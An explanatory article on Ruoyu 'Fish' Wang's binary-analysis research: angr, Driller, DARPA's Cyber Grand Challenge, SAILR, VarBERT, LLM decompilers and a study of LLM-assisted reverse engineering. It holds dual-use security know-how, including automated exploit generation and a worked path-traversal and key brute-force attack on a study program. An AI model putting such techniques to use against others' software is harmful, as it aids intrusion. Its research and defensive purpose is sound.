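# Ruoyu "Fish" Wang on language models in binary analysis and AI's cyber capabilities

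## Wang's career, angr and the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

Ruoyu "Fish" Wang is a computer security researcher at Arizona State University. He works on binaries, the machine-code programs that a processor runs, and on reverse engineering, working out what a binary does without its source code. He co-founded angr, an open-source framework for analysing binaries, and is a core member of Shellphish, a hacking team that began in a university laboratory. Nearly all of his research is joint work, so "Wang's results" are usually a group's results.

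The work bears on AI because much of computer attack and defence involves analysing binaries. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code, that could read a binary as well as an expert would be as useful to someone looking for a way into other people's software as to a defender taking malware apart. Wang and his co-authors have measured several parts of that ability. Their tools are older than today's LLMs, and the later results are hard to interpret without knowing how much a system with no language model could already do in 2016.

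Wang received his bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in 2013 and worked on his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) from 2013 to 2018, according to his older homepage, *Ruoyu (Fish) Wang*. Giovanni Vigna and Christopher Kruegel supervised his doctorate in UCSB's security laboratory, the SecLab. He has been at Arizona State since 2018, according to ASU News' *NSF-funded project aims to mitigate malware and viruses* (2022).

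Wang is an associate professor at Arizona State University. *Fish Wang*, a profile on the engineering school's news site, gives that rank. Another university profile, also titled *Fish Wang*, has "associate professor" in the heading but "assistant professor" in the text, which looks like an old biography under a new title. That profile also gives 2018 as the year of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated hacking systems that took place in August 2016.

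### What compilation discards

People write most software in languages with named variables, declared types, comments and structured statements such as "if" and "while". A compiler translates this code into instructions for the processor, which needs almost none of these features to run it. A variable called "balance" becomes a register or a position in memory. Its type survives only indirectly, for instance in whether the program compares it as a signed or an unsigned number. Comments disappear, and a "while" loop becomes a comparison and a jump back to an earlier address.

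A decompiler is a tool that tries to reverse the translation. Many different source programs compile to the same machine code, so its output is partly a guess. (angr includes a decompiler, with its own algorithm for rebuilding "if" statements and loops.)

Analysts put up with this because they often have nothing else. Malware authors do not hand over their source code, and ASU News reported in 2022 that existing techniques could not recover it with satisfactory quality. Makers of routers and pacemakers also mostly ship their firmware, the device's built-in software, as binaries. Even when source code is available, it can mislead. *(State of) The Art of War* (Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues, 2016) cites XcodeGhost, a doctored copy of Apple's development tools. It inserted malicious code into more than 40 popular iOS apps at compile time, so reading the apps' source would not have revealed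 it.

### How angr works

angr was a group effort. *Yan Shoshitaishvili*, published by Arizona State University, credits it to Shoshitaishvili, now Wang's colleague there, and collaborators. Early slides from angr's developers date its start to September 2013 and list Christophe Hauser, Audrey Dutcher, John Grosen and Chris Salls alongside Wang.

They complained that binary analysis research kept producing prototypes that nobody else could run, so each new group started from scratch and nobody could compare methods fairly. *(State of) The Art of War* therefore rebuilt published techniques on one shared base. Once that base existed, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues needed only a weekend to reproduce one system that generates exploits automatically.

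angr starts an analysis by loading the binary and the libraries it depends on, connecting the references between them and laying everything out in a model of memory, roughly as an operating system would. It then translates the machine code into VEX, an intermediate language borrowed from the Valgrind project, in a step called lifting. Processor families have different instruction sets, and lifting lets researchers write an analysis once and apply it to ARM, MIPS, PowerPC and x86 programs.

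The next step is to recover the control-flow graph. Its nodes are basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no branching inside them, and its edges are the possible jumps between blocks. Direct jumps are easy to recover because the instruction contains the destination. Indirect jumps go to an address computed as the program runs, and missing one can hide all the code reached only through it. In the 2016 version, angr's more careful algorithm first followed both sides of every conditional branch and set the indirect jumps aside. For each indirect jump, it then started up to eight blocks earlier, executed forward with unknown values, and used a constraint solver to find the addresses the jump could reach. If there were fewer than 256, angr added them to the graph.

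Executing with unknown values is symbolic execution, and a small example shows why it is powerful. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number x and continues only if 3x + 1 = 100. Someone guessing at random succeeds once in 2³² tries, about 4.3 billion. At a thousand guesses a second that takes around fifty days on average. angr instead stores a symbol for x. After the multiplication and the addition, the register holds the expression 3x + 1 rather than a number. At the comparison the execution splits in two, and each copy keeps the condition that led to it: 3x + 1 = 100 on one path, 3x + 1 ≠ 100 on the other. angr passes the first condition to a solver called Z3, which returns x = 33. (32-bit arithmetic wraps around at 2³², but 3 is odd, so no other value works.)

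All of this happens in emulation. Portland State University's course page *Symbolic Execution with angr* points out that the target's instructions do not run natively on the analyst's processor, which makes the method much safer for studying malware than running the sample.

### Path explosion and Driller

The splitting is also a weakness, because a program with n independent branches in a row has up to 2ⁿ paths. *(State of) The Art of War* gives a short example program in which one loop checks 100 characters of input and counts the Zs. If the count is between 8 and 16, the program has a buffer overflow, meaning it writes past the end of reserved memory. Each character doubles the number of paths, so there can be 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 10³⁰, and symbolic execution will probably never reach the bug.

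Fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until it crashes, can find that overflow by luck. But the same program has another overflow behind a test for one exact 32-bit number, which the solver passes at once and the fuzzer gets stuck on. Modern fuzzers such as American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) keep any input that reaches new code and mutate it further, but a guess that is close to the right number reaches no more code than one that is far off, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it to build on.

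*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016), which Wang and Shoshitaishvili co-authored, combines fuzzing with symbolic execution. It treats a program as a set of compartments separated by checks for specific input values. The fuzzer, AFL, explores a compartment with little computation until it stops finding new code. Driller then traces each input AFL has collected symbolically, with every byte fixed to its known value, so there is only one path to follow and the number of paths doesn't explode. Where the trace passes a branch whose other side AFL has never reached, Driller lifts the restriction and uses a solver to find an input that takes that side. AFL then continues from the new input.

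AFL and the solver took turns on one of their test programs, which models electrical circuits. AFL stalled after 58 basic blocks because the program required a mode number of either 13980 or 809110. The solver supplied both. Another check stopped AFL almost immediately, but the solver got past it, and AFL found 271 more blocks. A third round of solving produced valid codes for circuit components. By mutating those inputs, AFL reached code that lacked a safety check and crashed the program after about two and a quarter hours.

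Across 126 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge's qualifying round, with up to 24 hours for each, symbolic execution alone crashed 16, fuzzing alone 68 and Driller 77, so fuzzing accounted for most of Driller's crashes. Fuzzing stalled on 41 programs, and symbolic execution found useful new inputs for only 13 of those. In those 13, symbolic execution directly found about 15% of all the block-to-block transitions the experiment discovered, and fuzzing from its inputs found another 57%. Driller's 77 crashes matched the score of the qualifier's best team, though Stephens and colleagues concede that they had extra time to prepare and could refine the tool as they went.

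### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Vigna founded Shellphish at UCSB in 2005 to play capture the flag (CTF) at the DEF CON hacker convention. In a CTF, teams break into programs to obtain hidden strings. In 2013 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a CTF for cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, exploit and fix software flaws without human help. More than a hundred teams showed interest. Shoshitaishvili led Shellphish's entry, and Wang was one of about a dozen people who worked on it. They built their system for the June 2015 qualifier in two and a half weeks and became one of seven finalist teams.

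The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, describe 95 rounds of at least five minutes each and 82 sets of previously unseen programs. All seven systems defended copies of the same programs, and in each round a system's score for a program was a product of three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 100 and fell if a patch slowed or broke the program. Replacing a program with a patched version also set its availability to zero for a round. Security was 2 if no opponent had exploited the program that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation ranged from 1 to 2, rising with the share of opponents the system exploited.

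Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, ran the whole process without human help on 64 servers. Driller looked for crashes, and other components turned them into exploits, for example by tracing an overflow symbolically and solving for an input that made the program jump to code of the attacker's choosing. Patcherex, the patching tool, rewrote the binaries using a method for disassembling and reassembling programs that Wang later published as first author. It added general protections rather than repairing the specific flaw. It also added some traps for rivals, including an instruction that froze a common emulator and, during the final, the organisers' visualisation system.

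Mechanical Phish came third, behind ForAllSecure's Mayhem and TECHx's Xandra. DARPA (2016) confirmed the placing, which carried a $750,000 prize, on 7 August after extra verification.

The placing is a poor guide to how good the system was. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 program sets, more than any rival, and leaked secrets on the fewest. It lost its points through strategy. An undisturbed program earned 200 points a round even for a team with no exploit of its own, and a successful attack cut that to 100, so the round lost to a patch cost as much as two rounds of being hacked. The team expected opponents to exploit about 70% of the programs and patched nearly everything. In UC Santa Barbara's *Cyber Gladiators*, team member Nick Stephens explained that in the human version of the game everything does get exploited. Here very little did. Team Shellphish later recalculated the score under other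 strategies:

| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch almost everything (what happened) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Patch a program only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Connect, then do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |

These hypotheticals come from a competitor, and there is a stronger one in Mayhem's favor. A fault took Mayhem offline for most of the second half. Up to round 49, while it was still submitting exploits, it had broken into 10 program sets, compared with 6 for Mechanical Phish. The claim that Shellphish had the best exploitation system holds for the full day, but it depends partly on Mayhem's breakdown.

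Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in over 40 binaries but produced only 15 exploits. Some of the gap came from ordinary bugs, including a stray line of code that switched off part of the exploitation system for any challenge made of several binaries. The 2018 article *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues), which Wang also co-authored, attributes the rest to the system's "bag of techniques" approach. A human attacker will often steer a program into a convenient state before triggering the flaw. Mechanical Phish could not go back and do this, so it depended on the fuzzer happening to produce a crash with the program already in a suitable state.

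The contest environment also made binary analysis easier. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. It had seven system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system), while Linux has more than 300, and a symbolic engine needs a model of each one a program uses. Most of the binaries were small, and their authors had compiled nearly all of them without optimisation, which makes them easier to analyse. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubted that their patching method would work on large real-world software, and Team Shellphish called the whole system "a glorified research prototype".

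Shellphish had also qualified for that year's human CTF at DEF CON, and ran Mechanical Phish there alongside its human players. The system used the inputs that people typed while exploring a target as starting points for its own search. According to the 2018 article, more than half of the vulnerabilities that the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish building on human input, and some were in parts of a program it could not have reached alone. The article does not give the underlying counts. It presents the result as a reason to try reversing the usual division of labour, with the automated system running the analysis and handing small tasks to people, experts or not.

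## Recovering source code: SAILR and VarBERT

In 2024 Wang was the last author of two papers on recovering information about source code that is lost in compilation. One introduced SAILR, an algorithm that rebuilds a function's "if" statements and loops using rules drawn from compilers. The other introduced VarBERT, a neural network that guesses what the programmer called each variable. In both papers, the researchers evaluated decompilers by how close their output came to the original source, which the researchers had because they compiled open-source programs themselves.

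Decompilation was already an old subject. Cristina Cifuentes wrote a doctoral thesis on it in 1994, and Wang has given a talk titled *30 Years into Scientific Binary Decompilation*.

### Where spurious gotos come from

Once a decompiler has a function's control-flow graph, it has to express the graph as C code. This step is called control-flow structuring, and most decompilers do it by matching parts of the graph to known shapes. If a block branches two ways and the branches meet again, the decompiler writes an if-else, and if an edge leads back to an earlier block, it writes a loop. When part of the graph fits no known shape, the decompiler removes an edge, writes it as a "goto" (a jump to a labelled line) and tries again on the simpler graph. A goto that was not in the source code is called spurious.

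*Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C* (Basque, Bajaj et al., 2024) argues that decompilers shouldn't aim to eliminate every goto. Programmers wrote 3,754 gotos into version 6.1 of the Linux kernel, and a decompiler that removes them produces code that is further from the source. Two earlier structuring algorithms, DREAM and rev.ng's Combing, eliminate all gotos, which programmers have distrusted since Edsger Dijkstra's 1968 letter against them.

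So Basque and colleagues looked for the cause of the spurious gotos. They took 1,150 functions from Coreutils, the standard Unix command-line tools, and compiled them with GCC, a widely used C compiler. Hex-Rays, the commercial decompiler in IDA Pro, produced 3,002 gotos for these functions. They switched off GCC's transformations until each goto disappeared, and traced all of them to nine kinds of transformation. About 17% of the spurious gotos come from optimisations that GCC applies even at its "no optimisation" setting.

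One of the nine is jump threading. Their example is a function called schedule_job, based on the kernel's job scheduler. Cut down to the part that matters, it looks like this:

```c
if (needs_next && fast_job) {
    next_job();
}
refresh_jobs();
if (fast_job)
    fast_unlock();
```

If execution went through the first block, fast_job must be true, so testing it again wastes time. GCC copies the call to refresh_jobs into the first block and jumps straight past the second test:

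```c
if (needs_next && fast_job) {
    next_job();
    refresh_jobs();
    goto unlock;
}
refresh_jobs();
if (fast_job) {
unlock:
    fast_unlock();
}
```

The program behaves as before and runs slightly faster. But the binary now contains a call that isn't in the source code, and a jump into the middle of an "if", which matches no standard shape.

The full function also has one real goto, which skips to the clean-up code when the mode is EARLY_EXIT. Phoenix, an older shape-matching algorithm, keeps that goto and adds two spurious ones. DREAM avoids all gotos by introducing conditions that were not in the source. In its output, fast_unlock runs if fast_job is true and either needs_next is false or the mode is not EARLY_EXIT. Both outputs still contain the duplicate call.

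### How SAILR undoes the optimisations

SAILR first structures the function as well as it can and records where gotos remain. Near each goto, it searches for pairs of statements that read and write the same locations, then extends each pair into the longest matching stretch of code. If both copies lead to the same next block, and at least one gets there by a goto, SAILR merges them. It then restores the condition that decides where execution goes next. In schedule_job, this leaves one call to refresh_jobs, an ordinary test of fast_job, and the programmer's own goto.

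Other optimisations merge code instead of duplicating it. If a function returns −1 in several places, GCC may keep one copy of the return and jump to it from the others. SAILR replaces each of these gotos with a copy of the block. It limits the copying because programmers often use gotos deliberately to reach shared clean-up code, and those should stay. It also rebuilds "switch" statements that GCC has turned into nested "if"s, and it recognises some calls that never return, so that it doesn't draw an edge from them to the code that follows. SAILR repeats the process until nothing changes, because compilers apply optimisations on top of one another and undoing one can expose another.

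### Fewer gotos at the same distance

Basque and colleagues measure closeness to the source by graph edit distance, which is the smallest number of changes, such as adding or deleting a node or an edge, that turns one control-flow graph into the other. For schedule_job, the distance is 0 for SAILR's output, 2 for Phoenix's and 21 for DREAM's. Computing the exact distance is usually impractical for graphs of more than about 12 nodes, so for the main test they used an approximation that splits the graph into regions and adds up the regions' distances.

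The test covered 7,355 functions from 26 popular Debian Linux packages, compiled at O2, a common optimisation setting. It included Ghidra, the US National Security Agency's free decompiler, as well as Hex-Rays.

| | Gotos | Average distance from source |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | 1,367 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 22.64 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 22.52 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 25.50 |
| Phoenix | 8,497 | 22.64 |
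| DREAM | 0 | 45.99 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 71.29 |

Removing every goto took DREAM's and rev.ng's output much further from the source, which supports the paper's main argument. SAILR produces less than half as many gotos as Hex-Rays, but the two have practically the same distance, so the table doesn't show that SAILR's output is structurally closer to the source. Phoenix has the same average distance as SAILR with more than three times the gotos, so the measure barely reflects how many gotos the output has. It is also very noisy on large functions. In one case the exact distance was 4 and the approximation gave 306.

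The scores for Phoenix, DREAM and rev.ng come from versions that Basque and colleagues wrote inside a new decompiler they built for angr. They wrote their own versions because Phoenix was never open source, DREAM's code could no longer be built, and rev.ng's decompiler crashed on most of the Coreutils programs.

SAILR's advantage held with other versions of GCC and with the Clang compiler. With Clang, it left 167 gotos, compared with 454 for Hex-Rays. The advantage nearly disappeared with Microsoft's compiler (12 against 14), though that test covered only 45 functions. On unoptimised code, SAILR removed too many gotos. It left 426 where the source had 1,000, so it must have removed at least 574 that programmers wrote. SAILR is also slow, averaging about five seconds per function on Coreutils, compared with 0.03 for Hex-Rays, and taking ten minutes in the worst case.

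All of this assumes that the original source is the right target. Basque and colleagues defend the assumption for popular, well-maintained projects, where the source is presumably good code. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 30 people reconstructed source code by hand, and found that edit distance fell as the attempts compiled to something nearer the target binary. This is decent evidence that the distance tracks closeness to the source, but not that closer code is easier to understand, because nobody in that experiment answered questions about what the code did. I expect the assumption to be weakest for malware, whose writers may not care whether their code is readable.

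### Guessing the names

Even perfectly structured output is full of variables called v1 and v2. Pal, Bajaj and colleagues trained VarBERT to replace these names (*Len or index or count, anything but v1*, 2024). VarBERT adapts BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in blanks. Given the line "total = total + price[i]" with "total" hidden, the network predicts the missing word from the code on both sides. The penalty for each blank is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the right word. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6.

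Pal and colleagues trained VarBERT in three stages. It first learned to fill in randomly chosen blanks in 5.2 million C functions written by people, then to fill in only the variable names in the same functions. Finally, they fine-tuned it to predict variable names in decompiler output. The first two stages matter because human-written source code is easier to collect than decompiled code with known correct names. Without them, accuracy on optimised code decompiled by IDA fell from 54.43% to 39.83%.

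During fine-tuning, VarBERT also predicts whether each variable existed in the source. Decompilers often add extra variables, for instance when a program copies a value to memory and back. The training penalty for each variable adds a term for its name to a term for its origin. VarBERT predicts the origin correctly about 80% of the time on O2 code decompiled by IDA and 87% on O2 code decompiled by Ghidra.

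The decompiled code came from VarCorpus, a data set that Pal and colleagues built from Gentoo Linux packages. They compiled each program with debugging information, which records the real variable names, then decompiled it with and without that information and matched the two outputs. But debugging information also records types, which change the decompiler's output, so a network trained on this code would learn from cleaner input than any analyst has. The researchers therefore rewrote the debugging information to keep the names but replace the real types with generic ones.

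On O2 binaries, VarBERT's first guess exactly matched the programmer's variable name 54.43% of the time for IDA and 54.49% for Ghidra. Near matches, such as "buf" for "buffer" or "enable" for "enabled", counted as failures. These figures come from a random split of functions, so VarBERT had usually trained on other functions from the same program. When Pal and colleagues held out whole binaries, accuracy dropped to 42.40% for IDA and 40.49% for Ghidra. These lower figures are a better guide to the accuracy an analyst would get on an unfamiliar program. VarBERT can only choose from names it met in training, so it cannot recover a name that appears only in the new program.

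### Why the 2021 score was higher

An earlier version of VarBERT, which Wang also co-authored, scored far higher, but on a different data set that had a serious flaw. *Variable Name Recovery in Decompiled Binary Code using Constrained Masked Language Modeling* (Banerjee, Pal and colleagues, 2020, posted online in 2021) reports that it recovered the exact name up to 84.15% of the time. The data set was made for an earlier system called DIRE.

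DIRE's dataset came from C projects on GitHub, where many repositories contain the same code. In the similar dataset for its successor, DIRTY, 379 users had a repository called "linux". As a result, 79.9% of the functions in DIRE's test set were also in its training set. DIRE's accuracy was 74.3% overall but only 35.3% on functions that weren't in the training set, which implies roughly 84% on those that were. DIRTY's accuracy likewise fell from 66.4% overall to 36.9% on new functions. High accuracy on functions from the training set is of little use, since analysts already have tools that recognise known library code by its signature.

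Banerjee and colleagues knew about the overlap and report 84.15% as the score on unseen functions, so the overlap shouldn't account for it. But in the same paper, the model scores only 74.7% on the unseen functions of the validation set, a second held-out sample of about the same size. Three years later, Pal and colleagues measured the redesigned VarBERT at 61.49% on DIRE's data. The papers don't explain these gaps, and I wouldn't rely on the 84.15%. Even if it is correct, it was measured on a different set of programs from the 54%, so the drop doesn't mean VarBERT got worse.

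For a fairer comparison, Pal and colleagues retrained all three systems on the same set of about 400,000 unique functions from VarCorpus. VarBERT got 50.70% of names right, DIRTY 38.00% and DIRE 35.94%. (The paper's abstract swaps DIRTY's and DIRE's scores.) DIRTY's score includes cases where the "correct" answer was a decompiler's placeholder such as v2, and without those it falls to 18.55%. The same correction reverses the result on DIRTY's own data with the duplicates removed. DIRTY beats VarBERT there by 54.06% to 51.02% before the correction, but loses with 37.15% after it. I think the correction is right, because renaming v2 to v2 is useless, but the paper's claim that VarBERT is "strictly better" depends on it.

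### Do the names help?

Pal and colleagues also invited 34 students with some training in reverse engineering to a user study of VarBERT, and 27 finished. The students read 13 decompiled functions, each shown at random with or without VarBERT's variable names, and picked the best of four descriptions of what each function did.

With the names, they answered 66.67% of questions correctly, against 55.49% without, and took 110 seconds on average instead of 124. The four experts became more accurate (from 84% to 100%) but no faster. The four intermediate students sped up the most, from 141 seconds to 98. I wouldn't read much into the differences between skill levels, because the groups were so small.

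The larger problem is that VarBERT had correctly predicted at least 75% of the names in every function chosen for the study, well above its average. So the study shows that mostly correct names help people understand short functions, but not whether VarBERT helps when half its names are wrong. A confident but wrong prediction might be worse than v1. Analysts can now try VarBERT through a plugin called DAILA.

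### LLM decompilers

Both systems come from an earlier period. VarBERT has 45 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and in 2024 Pal and colleagues thought it was too early to decompile programs of reasonable size with neural networks alone. Since then, researchers have trained LLMs to write the whole function, including its structure, types and names. Some of these systems rewrite the output of a conventional decompiler, while others start from assembly, the human-readable form of machine code. The training data has also grown. *Decompile-Bench* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) offers millions of binary-source function pairs.

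Newer papers mostly measure whether the recovered code compiles and passes tests, which the SAILR and VarBERT evaluations did not. *ASAP* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an LLM Ghidra's output and a compressed representation of the assembly. It hides parts of Ghidra's output during training so that the model can't simply copy Ghidra's mistakes. On two sets of small benchmark functions, 71.9% of ASAP's outputs passed the tests, compared with 64.7% for the best earlier decompilation model, SK2Decompile, and 24.9% for Ghidra alone. Gemini-3.1-flash, a general-purpose model working from a prompt, reached 62.9%.

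The size of the lead over Ghidra depends on the set-up, though. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) used C versions of the same two benchmarks in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*. Ghidra's output passed on 81% and 73% of functions, while LLM4Decompile, which rewrites Ghidra's output, passed on 85% and 80%.

They also showed that decompiled code can pass the tests and still behave differently from the original. For each function, they used a fuzzer to generate many more inputs, then ran the original and the decompiled version on all of them. Of 12,133 decompiled versions that had passed every test supplied with the benchmarks, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on at least one input.

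One such function, decode6, converts a position number into coordinates in an image made of vertical bands. Each band is six columns wide except the last, which can be narrower. In an image 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, position 100 falls in the last band, which is four columns wide and starts at column 2 × 6 = 12. SK2Decompile used one variable for both the standard width and the last band's width, so it computed 2 × 4 = 8 and returned (8, −2) instead of (12, 6). It passed all ten of the benchmark's tests, none of which reaches the last band. On 100 generated inputs it got 70 right, while the plain output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays got all 100.

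The trade-off is clearer on real code. Across 291 functions from GitHub libraries, 90% of LLM4Decompile's outputs compiled, against 75% of Ghidra's, but 62% matched the original on every input, against 74% for Ghidra. On 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, 25 of LLM4Decompile's outputs compiled but no longer crashed on the input that triggers the flaw, so someone looking for bugs in them could conclude that the program was safe. None of Ghidra's outputs did this, but far fewer of them compiled (85, against 183).

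Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to invention by the LLM. Where Ghidra can't work out a type, it prints a placeholder such as "undefined4", so the analyst can see that something is missing. An LLM tends to fill the gap with something plausible. Among compilable outputs for the GitHub functions, 53% of those containing an introduced field, type or function call behaved incorrectly, compared with 20% of the rest. The link isn't necessarily causal, since harder functions may lead to both invention and error. But an LLM pipeline that edited Ghidra's output in place and left most placeholders alone got results close to Ghidra's own.

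VarBERT can't fail this way, because renaming a variable doesn't change what the code computes. SAILR could in principle, because it moves and merges code. Basque and colleagues checked only a small sample of its output by hand. Liu and colleagues tested none of the closed frontier models, so it's still unknown how often the best current LLMs invent things when decompiling real code.

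## Do language models help human analysts?

At DEF CON in 2016, Mechanical Phish did well when it could build on inputs that Shellphish's human players had typed. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017), which Wang co-authored, describes a "human-assisted cyber reasoning system" based on this finding. Mechanical Phish ran the analysis and, when it got stuck, sent small jobs to people, nearly all of them strangers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks.

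The workers needed no technical training. They saw a short description of a program, logs of earlier sessions with it and a list of messages that nobody had yet made it print. They tried to make the program do something new, and the fuzzer, AFL, then mutated their inputs. One program takes pizza orders and expects the crust first, then the cheese, then the toppings. The workers reached 52% of its code, while the automated tools reached 19%. Another program stores song lyrics but rejects certain words, and it prints a depressing message when it starts. The workers took that message as a hint and typed words from the forbidden list. AFL found the program's flaw within an hour when it started from their inputs, but not when it started from machine-generated ones.

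The test covered 85 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge:

| Configuration | Programs crashed |
|---|---|
| People alone | 1 |
| Fuzzing alone | 28 |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 36 |
| Fuzzing and people | 48 |
| All three | 56 |

People helped the fuzzer more than symbolic execution did, though the choice of programs favoured them, since the researchers left out programs whose input isn't readable text. The Mechanical Turk bill for all the experiments was about $2,000. (Five computer science undergraduates also took part, and they found the one bug that people found without a fuzzer.)

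The workers contributed a rough idea of what each program was for, which the automated tools of 2017 lacked. LLMs can now supply such ideas cheaply, including to a person running the analysis.

### Forty-eight analysts and two programs

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that helps. The paper, which Wang again co-authored, won a Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS, a major security conference. Zion Basque also led the work on SAILR.

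The researchers first surveyed 153 reverse engineers. They recruited mainly through their own contacts and looked for people who had already used LLMs for this work, so the sample doesn't represent the whole profession. About 64% used LLMs to summarise functions and 17% to look for vulnerabilities. Most found LLMs useful some of the time.

The survey answers determined the features of DAILA, the decompiler plugin that also offers VarBERT. For the experiment, an analyst could right-click on a function and ask an LLM to do one of six things:

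- summarise the function
- identify a known algorithm
- rename the function
- rename its variables
- look for vulnerabilities
- document a library function

DAILA sent the LLM the function's decompiled code with instructions and a small example of the expected answer. Participants could use a chat box for anything else. The default model was GPT-4o, but they could switch to GPT-4o-Mini, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini Pro. All of these are now far behind the best models.

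Twenty-four self-described novices and 24 self-described experts each analysed two programs written for the study, with the LLM switched on for one program, chosen at random. Each program had 26 functions and 400 to 500 lines of code. One program, Secrets, is a file manager that encrypts its users' files. Its "show" command doesn't check where a file is, so "show ../admin/.shadow" prints a hash of the administrator's key. The key depends on only two bytes, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible keys. An attacker can hash them all, see which one matches and decrypt the secret file.

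Participants had to explain the attack in writing, not carry it out. They worked in IDA Pro and could read the code but not run it. Two researchers scored each write-up from 0 to 8, with seven points for specific observations, such as the weak key, and an eighth for a fully correct solution. The main measure was the understanding rate, the score divided by the minutes spent. Someone who earned 4 points in 50 minutes would have a rate of 0.08.

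In total, the researchers recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 LLM interactions, split almost evenly between experts and novices.

### Did novices catch up with experts?

Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without the LLM and 0.07 with it. Basque and colleagues calculated the improvement as 98.55% from the unrounded figures, and it was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Experts improved only marginally, and not significantly. With the LLM, novices' rates did not differ significantly from those of experts, whether or not the experts had it.

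The 98% figure is probably right, although elsewhere the paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the rise to 0.07 an improvement of only 17%. The 0.06 is probably a mislabelled average over all sessions, with and without the LLM. The "unaided" scores printed with it, 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, match the averages for all sessions, and the midpoint of 0.04 and 0.07 rounds to 0.06. It's unclear whether the novices understood more with the LLM or just stopped sooner, because either could double the rate and the paper doesn't report their assisted scores and times separately.

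The scoring may also have favoured the LLM. Five of the 16 points available across the two programs were for naming standard algorithms such as AES and Base64, a task LLMs do well. One novice was "kinda mind blown" by how fast the LLM recognised two of them.

The claim that novices reached expert level is weaker. Failing to find a difference doesn't show there is none, especially in a small study. With 24 people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To show that the groups were equivalent, the researchers would have had to choose a difference too small to matter and rule out anything bigger. They also don't report a direct test of whether novices gained more than experts, which is needed because similar effects can easily produce a significant gain in one group and a non-significant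 gain in the other.

Their own ranking of participants suggests that a gap between novices and experts remained. Of the ten people with the lowest understanding rates when using the LLM, nine were novices. If expertise no longer made a difference, the bottom ten would include at least nine novices by chance only about once in 200 times. The top ten had five novices and five experts. The LLM seems to have brought some novices to expert level while others remained far behind.

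Participants also classified themselves as experts or novices. The experts reported an average of six years of experience, compared with two for the novices, and scored higher, so the labels reflect some difference in skill. But if some of the "experts" were only fairly good, the novices had a smaller gap to close.

The two programs may not have been equally hard either. Both groups scored more than a point lower on Secrets than on the other program, although the paper reports no significant difference between the programs in unaided sessions. According to the text, 87% of participants found the programs similarly difficult, but the paper's table of responses shows 31 out of 48, or 65%. Because the researchers randomly chose which program came with the LLM, any difference in difficulty probably added more noise than bias.

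### What the LLM was good at

The clearest benefit for experts was in recognising standard algorithms. Basque's conference talk includes a decompiled function full of shifts, exclusive-ors and the unexplained number 1640531527. An analyst might spend a long time on it. The LLM answered that it decrypts one 64-bit block using TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm. (Strictly, the code is XTEA, a revised version that uses the key differently. The answer is close enough to let an analyst move on, but anyone who tried to decrypt the data with plain TEA would get gibberish.)

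On four functions that implement standard algorithms, experts with the LLM were much faster than experts without it, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the speedup: "2.4×", a 238% decrease in analysis time and "at least 248% faster". Time can't decrease by more than 100%, and 248% faster would mean about 3.5 times as fast. A safe reading is that experts with the LLM were more than twice as fast.

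Experts with the LLM were at least 314% slower on two functions with custom logic, according to the paper. The researchers suggest that experts spent the time they had saved elsewhere on this harder code. The LLM may also have misled them there, and the timings can't distinguish between the two explanations. Each comparison involved only about a dozen experts in each group.

The LLM's function names show a similar pattern. For standard algorithms, 85% of its names were right, against 66% of the names people chose. For the other functions, it got 57% right and people got 65%. The paper calls the first difference significant but prints p = 0.4, which is well above the usual 0.05 threshold and may be a misprint for 0.04. The second difference was not significant.

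People who wrote more names, types and comments themselves tended to understand the program better. The number that the LLM added had no such relationship with understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to an idea of what the code does, and that accepting a ready-made name skips this step. That's plausible, but people who already understand a function also find it easier to name. And in VarBERT's user study, ready-made names did help, though most of them were correct and the functions were short. The LLM certainly increased the volume. Experts went from 54 names, types and comments to 84 and novices from 41 to 67. (These are increases of 56% and 63%, not the "at least 66%" in the abstract.)

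### The buffer overflow that wasn't there

Three participants reported a buffer overflow that did not exist. Each had asked the LLM to look for vulnerabilities, and it had suggested one. This happened in three different functions, and the participants spent at least 231% more time than average on those functions. According to Basque's talk, all three then submitted an incorrect solution early.

The talk presents this as three hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. But participants used the vulnerability feature only 34 times, so the rate for that feature was closer to 9%. Both rates count only the false claims that reached a write-up. They leave out mistakes that participants caught earlier, as when an expert complained that the LLM had reported a use-after-free bug ("but it's not").

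The authors' blog post, published by EURECOM, a French research institute where one of them works, errs in the other direction by overstating how often the LLM misled people. It says people chased false leads from the LLM in about 20% of sessions. In the paper, 20 of the 96 write-ups contained some misunderstanding, and half of those came from sessions without the LLM.

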